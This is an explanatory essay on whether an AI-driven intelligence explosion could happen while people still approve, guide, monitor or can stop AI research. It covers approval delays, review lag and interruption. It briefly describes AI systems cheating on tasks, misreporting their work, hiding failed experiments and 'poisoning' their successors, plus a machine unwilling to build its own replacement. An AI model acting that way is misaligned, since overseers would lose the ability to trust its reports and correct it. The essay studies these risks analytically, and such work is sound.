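# Whether an intelligence explosion can occur while humans remain in the decision loop

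## What an intelligence explosion is and what it means to be in the loop

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that help to build their successors. The idea dates from the 1960s and was long speculative. It has become a practical matter because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now use those models to write code, run experiments and prepare the next model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, argues that automating AI research might soon set off such an explosion, though it calls the evidence preliminary.

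Much of the dispute is about what role people would play. Some writers picture a process that runs by itself while its former operators look on. Others expect people to keep choosing the goals, approving each new model, or at least holding the power to stop the work, and ask whether progress could still speed up so dramatically under those conditions. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as an explosion and as being "in the loop", and writers use both terms loosely.

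### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. In *The Singularity* (2016), the philosopher David Chalmers explains why the process would continue. People designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the second machine, and to the one after that.

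Chalmers adds a condition: the sequence follows if every machine in turn does what it is capable of. Good's premises establish only an ability, which a company, a government or the machine itself might decline to use. Good (1962) had already raised the last possibility in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, remarking that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement and proposing to let it enlarge itself instead.

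In that earlier essay, people would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it how it was made, and then "ask it to design" a larger and more economical one. Good also thought that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. By 1965 he gave people a smaller role and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Quotations of the passage often drop this proviso, but an extract on Bookmate includes it.

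The argument doesn't specify how long each step takes. A series of ever better machines, one per decade, would satisfy every premise. The word "explosion" adds a claim about speed. Good explained in 1962 that he used "explosive" to mean far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. That claim needs its own support, and most recent research on the subject tries to test it.

### The loop in AI development today

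Good's loop starts with a machine that already surpasses every human intellectually, but the loop inside today's companies started with systems that could take over only parts of the work. People there still do some of the work at every stage.

A round begins with ideas, such as a different training method or a new source of data. A person or an AI system turns each idea into code and runs small experiments to see whether it helps. The developer then puts the most promising changes into a large training run, which according to Chan and colleagues can take three months or more, and usually refines the resulting model with further, shorter training. It then evaluates the model to find out what it can do and whether it behaves as intended. Finally, the developer deploys the model internally, where it helps with the next set of ideas, code and experiments. One such round, from existing systems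 to a more capable successor, is a generation.

AI systems have taken on some of these stages more than others, and writing code most of all. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In some settings, AI systems are also better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But they still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, and people have to step in.

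The acceleration would come from the last stage feeding the first. Better AI systems would provide a larger and faster research workforce, which would then produce better AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate the possible size of this workforce using OpenAI's computing power alone, which is enough to generate about 10^13 tokens (the units of text a model processes) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could generate 20 million researcher-days of work each day. Allowing a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand researchers frontier companies employ. The estimate assumes AI systems that do not yet exist, with expert-level research ability and running costs no higher than today's. It also measures only the amount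 of research labour, and Chan and colleagues concede that any number of mediocre researchers may fail to replace one genius.

The speed of the feedback loop depends on what the AI systems improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops by their delays. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other non-hardware inputs to a model. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, while refining an existing model takes much less time. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but producing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, each of which takes years to build.

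Once a company finds a software improvement, it can use it almost immediately on the machines it already owns. For this reason, most of the recent debate, including the analysis by Chan and colleagues, concerns an explosion driven by software alone, with the stock of chips roughly constant. This speed also makes the human role more pressing. Construction schedules and factory capacity slow a hardware loop regardless of what anyone decides, which gives people years to notice and react. Without those delays, human decisions may become one of the slowest parts of the process.

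Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that a software explosion would accelerate over time, rising to about 90% once all three loops are running. These estimates depend largely on the returns to research effort, meaning whether a growing AI workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Davidson and colleagues explicitly set aside human bottlenecks such as regulation, so their estimates don't show what happens when people must agree to each round.

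### Two kinds of definition

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its speed, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. At ten times the present pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. The definition does not depend on who does the work or who gives permission. Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to involve an "unprecedentedly rapid series of decisions" to train and deploy new systems, and they discuss how public policy should govern those decisions, which presupposes that somebody can still make them. The route they describe relies on very extensive automation, but this is a claim about causes, which evidence could overturn without changing the definition.

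Other researchers include autonomy in the definition. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. When the term "intelligence explosion" first came up, they defined it as AI developing more advanced AI, which develops still more advanced AI, faster and better each time, so that capabilities grow exponentially. In this definition, the process sustains itself past a certain point and "no longer requires human intervention".

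Suppose that a company makes ten years of progress in one year, and that a committee has to approve every new model before training starts. This is an intelligence explosion by the first definition but not by the second, because the process cannot continue without the committee. The second definition rules out an explosion while people hold a required place in the loop, but only through its wording, regardless of what AI systems can do. It also leaves out people whom the process does not need. A process that does not require human intervention may still allow it, so someone with only a stop button could be present at an explosion by either definition. The question worth investigating is whether years of AI progress can fit into months while people approve, direct or remain able to stop the work.

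Chan and colleagues take an intermediate notion from the economist Tom Cunningham and his co-authors, who call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can keep progress accelerating without any *growth* in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues regard this condition as necessary for a software-driven explosion. It does not exclude people from the loop, because a fixed staff of researchers could remain indispensable throughout.

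The mathematical literature sometimes uses a much stricter standard, a singularity, where growth approaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates it with a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Each doubling of computing speed doubles the speed of the AI researchers who work on the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord proves that a singularity of this kind requires the time for one round of the loop to shrink towards zero fast enough. Any fixed minimum rules it out, whether it comes from a training run or from a person who needs a day to read a report. But he is not sure that anyone in the field expects literal infinity, and growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed minimum. Even if a person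 had to spend a day reading in each round, a year's progress could still happen in five weeks.

"Recursive self-improvement" is a broader term than "intelligence explosion". Ord applies it to any case in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, from those where people still do almost all the work to those where they do none, and whether or not the gains build up. In this sense, recursive self-improvement with people in the loop is already under way. It is still an open question how fast it can become before people must either slow it down or leave the loop.

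### Four roles for people

A person can be "in the loop" in at least four ways: by carrying out the work, setting its aims, approving each step, or being able to stop it. Other writers classify involvement differently. Eric Drexler, who studies how to organise advanced AI, distinguishes three kinds. The four used here are easy to tell apart in the example of a company considering whether to train a successor to its best model.

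The people who carry out the work assemble the data, write the training code, run trials to choose the settings and repair the run when it fails. AI systems already do a large part of this, and the share they do is the usual measure of how far AI research and development is automated. At full automation they could do every task, so the company would need no human labour to produce the successor. People might still be in the loop in other ways, for example if the laboratory needed a person's approval to proceed.

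Setting the aims means deciding what the successor should be good at, how much computing power it may use and which safety conditions it must meet. People still do this in the middle stage of automation that Field and colleagues describe, where AI handles research sub-tasks and people keep the high-level direction. It need not take much time, since one instruction can serve for many rounds. But a broad instruction leaves many smaller choices to whoever carries it out, and some of those may affect the finished model more than the instruction does.

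With an approval step, training cannot begin until a particular person or committee agrees. This delays every round, even when nothing is wrong, and the delay matters more as the rest of the cycle gets faster. A two-week review lengthens a six-month cycle by less than a tenth, but if AI systems cut the rest of the cycle to two weeks, the same review doubles its length. The total delay also depends heavily on whether a company requires approval for every experiment, for every large training run, or only for releasing a finished model to its own researchers.

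Someone who can only interrupt does not have to approve training before it starts, but can halt the run or withdraw the new model and return to the old one. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing for this at data centres by developing ways to pause particular AI research workloads. The power to interrupt causes no delay unless someone uses it. Its value depends on the response lag, which is the time it takes to detect a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision, because the process keeps running in the meantime. If the person responsible falls asleep, the new model's training continues, whereas under an approval rule it would not have started.

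Scientists have proposed making human approval an international rule. In March 2024, a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing brought together Chinese and Western researchers. Signatories of its statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would rule out any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it would apply to an AI system that trained its own successor.

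Field and colleagues leave out the last two words of the rule when they quote it, but those words greatly change what it allows. If the rule required only approval, a laboratory could automate every task and still comply, so long as a person agreed to each new model. If people must also assist, they keep a share of the work, and on a strict reading a system able to build its successor unaided would already break the rule, even if it always asked for approval first. Neither version limits speed. A company could comply while producing a new model every week if its staff helped with and approved each one, and even very slow self-improvement would break the rule if an AI system did it without permission. The wording also doesn't settle whether one approval may cover a year of successive models or each model needs its own. IDAIS says developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that their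 systems will not break the rule, but its statement is a non-binding proposal.

There are five main views on whether an explosion, in the sense of speed, is compatible with any of these roles. The first is that AI research contains steps that people must carry out or approve, and that these steps keep the whole process too slow to explode. The second is that people can work outside the research loop, where they can set aims and supervise results without holding up the work. The third is that people can always stop the process, even if they are slow to do it. The fourth, more pessimistic view is that competition will lead companies and states to drop any human steps that slow them down. The fifth is an objection to the delay itself, on the ground that every month spent waiting for people postpones medical cures and other benefits of faster progress.

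## The view that required human steps prevent an explosion

People read, discuss and decide at about the same pace as they did before AI systems could write code. If every generation of AI has to wait for people to do these things, speeding up the machines helps less and less, because the human steps take up a growing share of the total time. On this view, an explosion is impossible as long as human steps are required, even if people approve everything.

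The view rightly starts from the premise that a feedback loop need not run away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a global catastrophe, points out that positive feedback does not by itself imply any particular law of growth. It lists human decisions among the possible limits, along with computing power, energy, data and diminishing returns.

A step might need a person for two reasons. AI systems may not yet do it well enough, as with choosing the few research ideas that deserve a large training run, or a company or a law may reserve it for people, as with approving a new model. Better AI systems would gradually take over the work they now do badly, but an approval rule stays in force until somebody changes it.

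### Researchers on human time

Some of the clearest statements that people are the slow part come from interviews by Field and colleagues, who invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 accepted. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. The team found seven of the 25 through papers on self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, what companies would do with such systems, and what could go wrong.

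Seventeen participants described a similar path. AI tools first speed up individual researchers, whose oversight still limits the pace. AI then handles parts of a project under human direction, and eventually carries out whole research cycles. A scientist at a frontier developer thought the decisive change would come once models could judge their own answers, removing "one massive binding constraint, which is human time". A professor from China thought people would become the bottleneck at the last stage, and that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

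Both of them accept that people are the slow part, but neither finds this reassuring. Someone who expects people to stay in the loop can conclude that their pace limits everything else, but the same premise suggests a large and possibly sudden acceleration if companies are expected to remove them. Human slowness can also be a worry in itself. In 17 of the interviews, participants feared that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and 20 of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

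The interviews also suggest which work might stay with people longest. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was validation, since AI systems can produce ideas easily but somebody has to tell the good ones from the bad. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which. The student thought models tend to learn what is typical in their data, not what is exceptional. If so, people's judgement could remain necessary long after AI writes all the code. The forecasting results that Chan and colleagues cite are evidence against this, since models sometimes outdid human experts.

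These interviews can't show how large the human constraint is. Fewer than one in seven of the people invited took part, the sample was not random, and a single author sorted the answers into themes. The participants also disagreed. Those at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Insiders said they were confident because they had watched earlier objections fail, and sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. Human time was also not the constraint participants named most often. Eleven named computing power as a limit, and five named data.

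### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s, the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a machine brings limited gains if part of the program has to run in sequence. Computer engineers use a formula based on his argument to calculate how much a slow part limits the speed of the whole. The same reasoning applies to a research project that only partly depends on people.

Suppose that a project takes one year, and that a share h of the year goes to steps that stay at human speed. AI systems do the rest s times faster than before. The human steps still take h, and the rest now takes (1 − h)/s. The speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one:

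speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If the human steps take up a tenth of a one-year project and AI does everything else 50 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/50 = 0.118 years, or about 43 days, which is a speed-up of about 8.5. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the human tenth, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

This is a strong argument for the view that required human steps prevent an explosion. Chan and colleagues use tenfold acceleration to illustrate an explosion. If people kept just a tenth of the work at their own speed, research would stay below that pace no matter how capable the machines became.

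The same arithmetic explains why the professor expected companies to remove people. In the example, the human steps originally took 10% of the time, but after the speed-up they take about 85% of the remaining time. Doubling the speed of the AI systems from 50 to 100 times would raise the overall speed-up only from 8.5 to 9.2, while automating half of the human steps instead would raise it to 14.5. The more AI accelerates its own share of the work, the more a company gains by reducing the human share, and reducing h below a tenth raises the limit above 10.

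The formula also assumes that every unit of progress needs the same amount of human time. This is reasonable when a person has to repair each failed experiment, but less so when a committee approves finished models, because its review may take two weeks whether the improvement is small or enormous.

### Generations with an approval step

If a company takes 12 months to produce its first generation of AI, and each generation halves the time needed for the next, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and so on. Without human steps, infinitely many generations would finish within 24 months. This is Solomonoff's series with a shorter first step.

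If each generation also needs a two-week approval step, the first n generations take 24 × (1 − 2^−n) months of machine work plus 2n weeks of approval. At the end of the second year, when the unsupervised series would have produced infinitely many generations, the company has completed three. By the tenth generation, the machine work takes less than a day and approval takes almost all of the time. The pace settles at one generation every two weeks, or 26 a year.

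If each generation doubles the capability of the system, 26 generations multiply it by 2^26, or about 67 million, in a single year. With a three-month approval step there are four generations a year, and capability grows 16-fold. The outcome changes just as drastically with the gain per generation:

| Approval step | Generations a year | Yearly growth if each adds 10% | Yearly growth if each doubles capability | Yearly growth if each multiplies it by ten |
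|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 26 | 12-fold | 67 million-fold | 10^26-fold |
| One month | 12 | 3.1-fold | 4,096-fold | 10^12-fold |
| Three months | 4 | 1.5-fold | 16-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Six months | 2 | 1.2-fold | 4-fold | 100-fold |

The numbers are illustrative. The example assumes that the machine work halves steadily and that the committee always approves, and it leaves out diminishing returns, which would make each doubling harder than the one before. The committee exists so that it can refuse a model and stop the series, but the view discussed here is that the need for approval is enough to keep progress slow.

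In this example, requiring human approval does not keep progress slow enough to rule out an explosion. Before the acceleration, one doubling took a year. With the two-week approval step, there are eventually 26 doublings a year, which is clearly an explosion in the sense of speed. With the three-month step, there are four, which is fast but borderline. To keep progress below ten times its original pace, each approval would have to take more than about five weeks.

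Ord proves that a singularity cannot occur if every round takes at least some fixed minimum time. An approval step of constant length sets such a minimum, so the proof covers this case. He calls the duration of one round the generation time, by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease. A singularity requires both that generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite total and that the gains add up without limit, and an excess of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. If the nth round takes 1/n of the time of the first, the total time is infinite, and there is no singularity even if capability rises astronomically in each round. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of that time, the total is finite, and there is a singularity even if the gains get smaller every time, as long as they still add up without limit.

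But a floor on the generation time does little to limit growth short of infinity. Ord finds that if each round adds a fixed amount of capability, progress eventually becomes linear. If each round adds a fixed proportion, as in the example above, progress eventually becomes exponential. If the gain in each round equals the square of the current capability, growth is doubly exponential, even though no round ever gets shorter.

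Ord thinks an explosion would probably pass through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, until some part of the process cannot get any shorter. Growth then continues as a much faster exponential and levels off as the systems approach the limit of their ability. A required approval step would end the period of rising growth rates earlier and make the exponential that follows less steep. Progress could still be dangerously fast, as Ord points out that merely running the human trajectory at ten times the speed would deliver a decade of progress every year and bring many of the same risks.

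An approval step therefore prevents capability growth from accelerating without limit, but growth could still be fast enough to count as an explosion. Whether it is depends on how long the step takes and how much capability each generation gains.

### Limiting the gain instead of counting approvals

A rule that requires only approval limits how often a company may take a step, but not how large the step is. If every approval takes the same time, the company has a reason to make larger improvements in each generation and ask less often. In the table, tenfold improvements with a three-month wait produce far more progress in a year than 10% improvements with a two-week wait. Ord warns that big jumps between models would also take away society's chance to learn from the harmful effects of systems of intermediate ability.

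A cap on the gain in capability per period closes this gap. If a rule allowed at most one doubling every six months, capability could grow at most fourfold in a year, however many generations of models the company produced. Ord and Chan and colleagues both include limits of this kind among the possible restrictions on AI research. An approval step can complement such a cap, because people may want to reject a model for reasons unrelated to speed, such as signs that it deceives its users. The cap still limits the pace when they have no objections.

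The difficulty is in measuring capability. Ord notes that the progress of chess programs looks roughly linear on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, but exponential if one measures the odds of beating a given opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one, and "at most double" would mean something different on each. Chan and colleagues have a similar problem in their model, since it is unclear how to weigh doing the same tasks more cheaply against doing tasks that no earlier system could do. A regulator would have to choose a scale before setting a cap, and companies would have an incentive to improve in ways that the chosen scale doesn't measure. An approval rule is much easier to write, which may be part of its appeal.

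### Returns to research effort

In the generation model, every generation doubles capability regardless of how many came before, but real research usually gets harder as people exhaust the easy ideas. Chan and colleagues cite computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as fields where a constant rate of progress has required more and more researchers. If AI research is similar, an explosion might fade even if no committee slows it.

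Economists describe the balance with the returns to research effort, r. The model that Chan and colleagues use has the form

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ describes how much additional researchers contribute, given that some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The returns to research effort are the ratio λ/β. Roughly speaking, r is the number of times that software quality doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of the research workforce.

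After full automation, AI systems do all the research, so software that is twice as good provides twice as much research labour. If r is above 1, the added labour more than compensates for the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each round of improvement achieves less than the last, and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the pace stays constant. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

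The estimates at the centre of the debate come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the paper's central values for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. Chan and colleagues average the underlying parameters and calculate that if the first doubling of software efficiency took 4.5 months, each further doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before it. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

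In this calculation, an approval step could prevent an explosion or fail to, depending on how much progress each approval covers. Ten times the initial pace means one doubling about every two weeks. If a company needed a two-week approval for each doubling, the approvals would take up all of that time, so the pace would stay just below tenfold even with infinitely fast AI researchers. If it needed approval only after every four doublings, a 16-fold gain, the same two weeks would allow almost 40 times the initial pace.

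The estimates of r are very uncertain. The three 90% intervals run from about 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7, and from 1.1 to 3.2. Two of them include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill use the number of people who publish papers in a field as a proxy for research labour, so the result depends on how broadly the field is defined. Computing power also grew rapidly alongside the workforce during the period the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger machines. If so, the estimates of r are too high for a future in which the stock of chips stays roughly constant.

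Estimates of r could also be too low because most ignore improvements made after a model's initial training or in the software tools around it. They also treat a more capable system as if it were just a larger number of ordinary researchers. Ord cautions more generally that even an accurate measurement of returns over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on returns at levels of capability that no one has yet observed.

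The most important condition for the human role is that AI systems do all of the research. The calculation therefore cannot describe a laboratory where people still perform necessary tasks. It can describe one where people approve the results, if the model includes the delay this causes. A value of r above 1 is thus possible with or without human supervisors. It implies only that their approval, rather than the difficulty of research, might come to limit the pace.

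### Tasks that resist automation

AI may be unable to do some research tasks for years, or ever, and Amdahl's law suggests that even a small share of such tasks would slow the whole process. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility in an economic model with several research sectors. Progress in one sector helps the others, as when better software helps design better chips, and the additional output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

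Hard-to-automate tasks do not overturn this result, as long as automation advances quickly enough. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work stays at human speed, the whole can speed up at most 10 times. If AI then automates half of that tenth, the limit rises to 20, and another halving raises it to 40. The remaining human work always limits the speed-up, but progress keeps accelerating because that work keeps shrinking. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) raises similar questions about research in general, from cancer treatments to software. In his analysis, what AI can add depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks constrain the whole.

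This result concerns what could happen in principle. Chan and colleagues stress that there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow research. The models also omit much of what people now contribute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and his co-authors, leaves research taste and vision to future work, although Field's participants thought this ability the hardest to replace. It also leaves out the decision to automate, which determines whether people stay in the loop and which existing models tend to take as given.

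### Compute as a rival bottleneck

The supply of chips may be a tighter constraint than people. Researchers find and test software improvements by running experiments on chips, and an enormous AI workforce with the same number of chips might spend most of its time waiting to use them. How much this slows progress depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments.

Economists often represent the trade-off with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If compute stays fixed and research labour grows by a factor s, research speeds up by

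(a + (1 − a) × s^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight of compute, and ρ describes how easily labour can take its place. When ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements and there is a ceiling that no amount of labour can break through. Amdahl's law is the special case in which ρ is −1 and a is the share of work that stays slow.

The online post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with ρ = −0.2, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. With equal weights for labour and compute, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32. This is well above the tenfold pace of an explosion. With the same values, a tenfold speed-up would take about 800 times today's research labour. The 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would be enough to provide that labour.

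The ceiling depends heavily on ρ. With equal weights and ρ = −1, it falls to 2, and with ρ at zero or above, there is no ceiling. The post quotes the research organisation Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and ideas depend on each other in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by fitting two versions of the formula to data they assembled on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

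Their results support different conclusions depending on what kind of experiments AI research needs. Chan and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training by the same proportion. But it is unclear whether experiments must grow this much. Small tests might reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI systems might learn to do so better. Chan and colleagues conclude that more data is needed to answer the question.

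Accounting for compute could also undermine the estimates of r. An automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's article, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a version of the calculation that puts about two thirds of the weight on compute and one third on labour. Doubling labour alone then counts as only a third of a doubling in research input, which cuts the effective returns to about a third and puts them below 1. On that assumption, a software-only explosion would fade even with no humans in the loop. The summary reports that Ho and Whitfill want to test such assumptions directly, for example by giving researchers randomly sized computing budgets and comparing what they achieve.

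### Whether approval behaves like a task that resists automation

Human approval looks like an extreme case of a hard-to-automate task. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues rely on automation to shrink every bottleneck eventually, but a rule that reserves a decision for people keeps AI from taking it over, however well AI might make it. More chips would not speed up the decision either, because people make it. In this respect, approval is a firmer limit than any gap in AI capabilities.

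In another respect, required approval is a weaker limit than a research task that only people can do. Such a task usually grows with the amount of research, so ten times as many experiments need ten times as much human work, but approval need not grow at all. A committee can approve the product of a million AI researchers as quickly as the product of a hundred, if it reads a report of the same length. Approval therefore works more like a minimum waiting time between generations than like a slow task within the research, and Ord's analysis shows that growth can be very rapid even with such a minimum.

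The closest comparison may be the large training run, which also sets a minimum time. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such runs would limit an explosion, but they describe how companies can get around them, by training more efficiently or by improving an existing model with shorter rounds of further training. Those shorter rounds would also avoid an approval rule that covers only new training runs, so a company could complete many cycles of improvement between meetings of the committee. Ord doubts that the shortest loops, in which an AI system rewrites the software around itself within seconds, could produce much improvement while the underlying model stays the same. Loops that last days or weeks might, so a rule meant to limit the pace would have to cover them.

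Approval would slow progress more if reviews grew longer with each generation. Both the generation model and the two-week calculation assume that every review takes the same time, although a more capable system may have more abilities to test and more ways to hide a fault. Suppose that the first review takes two weeks and each later one takes two weeks longer than the last. Even if the research took no time, the company would complete six generations in the first year and three in the second. If each generation doubled capability, the second-year gain would be eightfold instead of 67 million-fold, and the pace would continue to fall. For the view to hold, then, reviewers must take longer as the systems improve, and companies must wait for them instead of running the review alongside the research or abandoning it to keep up with a rival.

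## The view that oversight can stand outside the research loop

A company could run its reviews alongside the research, so that even slow reviews would not delay it. Drexler (2019) argues along these lines in *Reframing Superintelligence* that human oversight is compatible with fast recursive self-improvement. If he is right, people could keep an important role even during an intelligence explosion.

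In a report published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler rejects the traditional picture of a single machine that keeps rewriting itself and expects a growing collection of AI services, each of which performs some task for its users. *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence*, from the blog Slate Star Codex, describes this as a future in which AI "looks a lot like current AI, but better", and gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate. Developing new AI systems is also one of these services, so AI technology as a whole can improve itself even if no single system does. Drexler thinks this arrangement makes oversight easier, because people can test the components separately and watch what passes between them.

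### Drexler's argument

Drexler responds to the worry that competition will push companies to fully automate AI development and sacrifice safety for speed. He thinks this worry lumps together different kinds of research and different kinds of human involvement.

He separates basic research from applications. Basic research produces algorithms, model designs, training methods and research tools, which researchers use to do more basic research, so this is where recursive self-improvement takes place. Application development uses the same results to build systems that act on the world, such as self-driving cars, but is outside the feedback loop.

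The next premise is that basic research need not affect the world directly. A better training method has no effect until somebody trains a system with it and deploys that system. Drexler infers that whether people slow down recursive improvement is a question about basic research, whereas questions about risk are usually about applications.

He then divides human involvement into participation, guidance and monitoring. People participate when they act within the research loop, for example by choosing the next experiment, and the loop may have to wait for them. They guide research by setting its objectives and assessing its results. They monitor it by watching how information flows, where resources go and what the finished components can do, so they can intervene if something looks dangerous.

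Finally, Drexler holds that guidance and monitoring work from outside the loop. People's assessments can provide feedback for training the research systems, or help the systems that manage the research decide where to direct resources. The research continues while people form these assessments. Monitoring doesn't interfere with the research unless it gives someone a reason to step in.

If all this holds, humans slow research only by participating in it, and Drexler regards their participation as optional. He concludes that a company could pursue basic research at full speed without giving up any human role that safety might depend on.

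An approval step counts as participation under these definitions, because the research cannot continue until a person acts. The argument therefore covers people who set the aims or can interrupt the research, but it doesn't show that a company could have someone approve every generation without losing time.

Drexler also doesn't extend the argument to applications, which often need several rounds of development with extensive human involvement. He regards that involvement as part of the task, since the purpose is to give people what they want. Basic research could therefore advance quickly while its uses spread more slowly, at a pace closer to that of humans. This would still be an intelligence explosion in terms of speed, but many of its effects would arrive later.

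The argument is about what is possible, and Drexler offers no date for when research might become fully recursive. One commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, called his record of long-term prediction extremely poor. Another credited him with predicting in 1986 that a global hypertext system would exist within a decade, and recommended reading him to learn which technologies are possible, not when they will arrive. A poor forecasting record would therefore do little to weaken the oversight argument. But even if oversight need not slow research, companies may not organise their research in the way the argument requires.

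### An automated research group

Suppose a company sets up a group of AI systems to improve its training algorithms. People choose the metric, which is the computing power needed to train a small test model to a fixed score. They also limit how much computing power the group may use. The group proposes changes, tests them and keeps the best. Once a week, the company uses the improved algorithms to retrain the model the group runs on, which completes a generation. A team of reviewers then spends two weeks checking how the group used its resources and testing what the new model can do.

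If the group has to wait for the reviewers, they are participating, and each generation takes three weeks instead of one. If the group carries on, they are monitoring, and research continues at full speed. The difference grows as generations get shorter:

| Time to build a generation | Generations a year if research waits for the review | Generations a year if the review runs alongside | Later generations finished before the verdict |
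|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.9 | 2 | 0 |
| Two weeks | 13 | 26 | 1 |
| One week | 17 | 52 | 2 |
| One day | 24 | 365 | 14 |

If a group builds a new model every day and each review takes 14 days, monitoring allows 15 times as many generations a year as waiting for each review before building the next model. But by the time reviewers finish assessing each model, the group has built 14 more.

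A verdict that arrives after the next generation has begun comes too late for reviewers to approve that generation's starting point, and can only lead to an interruption. Suppose the reviewers discover that the tenth weekly model conceals failed experiments. By then, the eleventh and twelfth models exist, and the tenth helped build both. The company may have to discard all three and work out which of their results it can still trust. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems with unintended goals could "poison" the development of their successors, in which case going back a single generation would not be enough.

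Reviewing everything also takes more people as the research gets faster. If each review takes two weeks and a new generation arrives every week, the company needs two teams. If a generation arrives every day, it needs 14, or a single team can review only one model in 14. Some checks are much quicker. Software can monitor computing use and network traffic continuously and stop the group as soon as it exceeds a limit. It is harder to find out what a new model can do and whether it would behave differently outside the tests.

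Testing the group's members one by one may not be enough either. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned with what people intended than those of individual agents. Drexler anticipated that combinations of stable components could behave unexpectedly, but he thought developers could avoid this more easily than they could control a single agent that modifies itself.

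### AI assistance for the people outside

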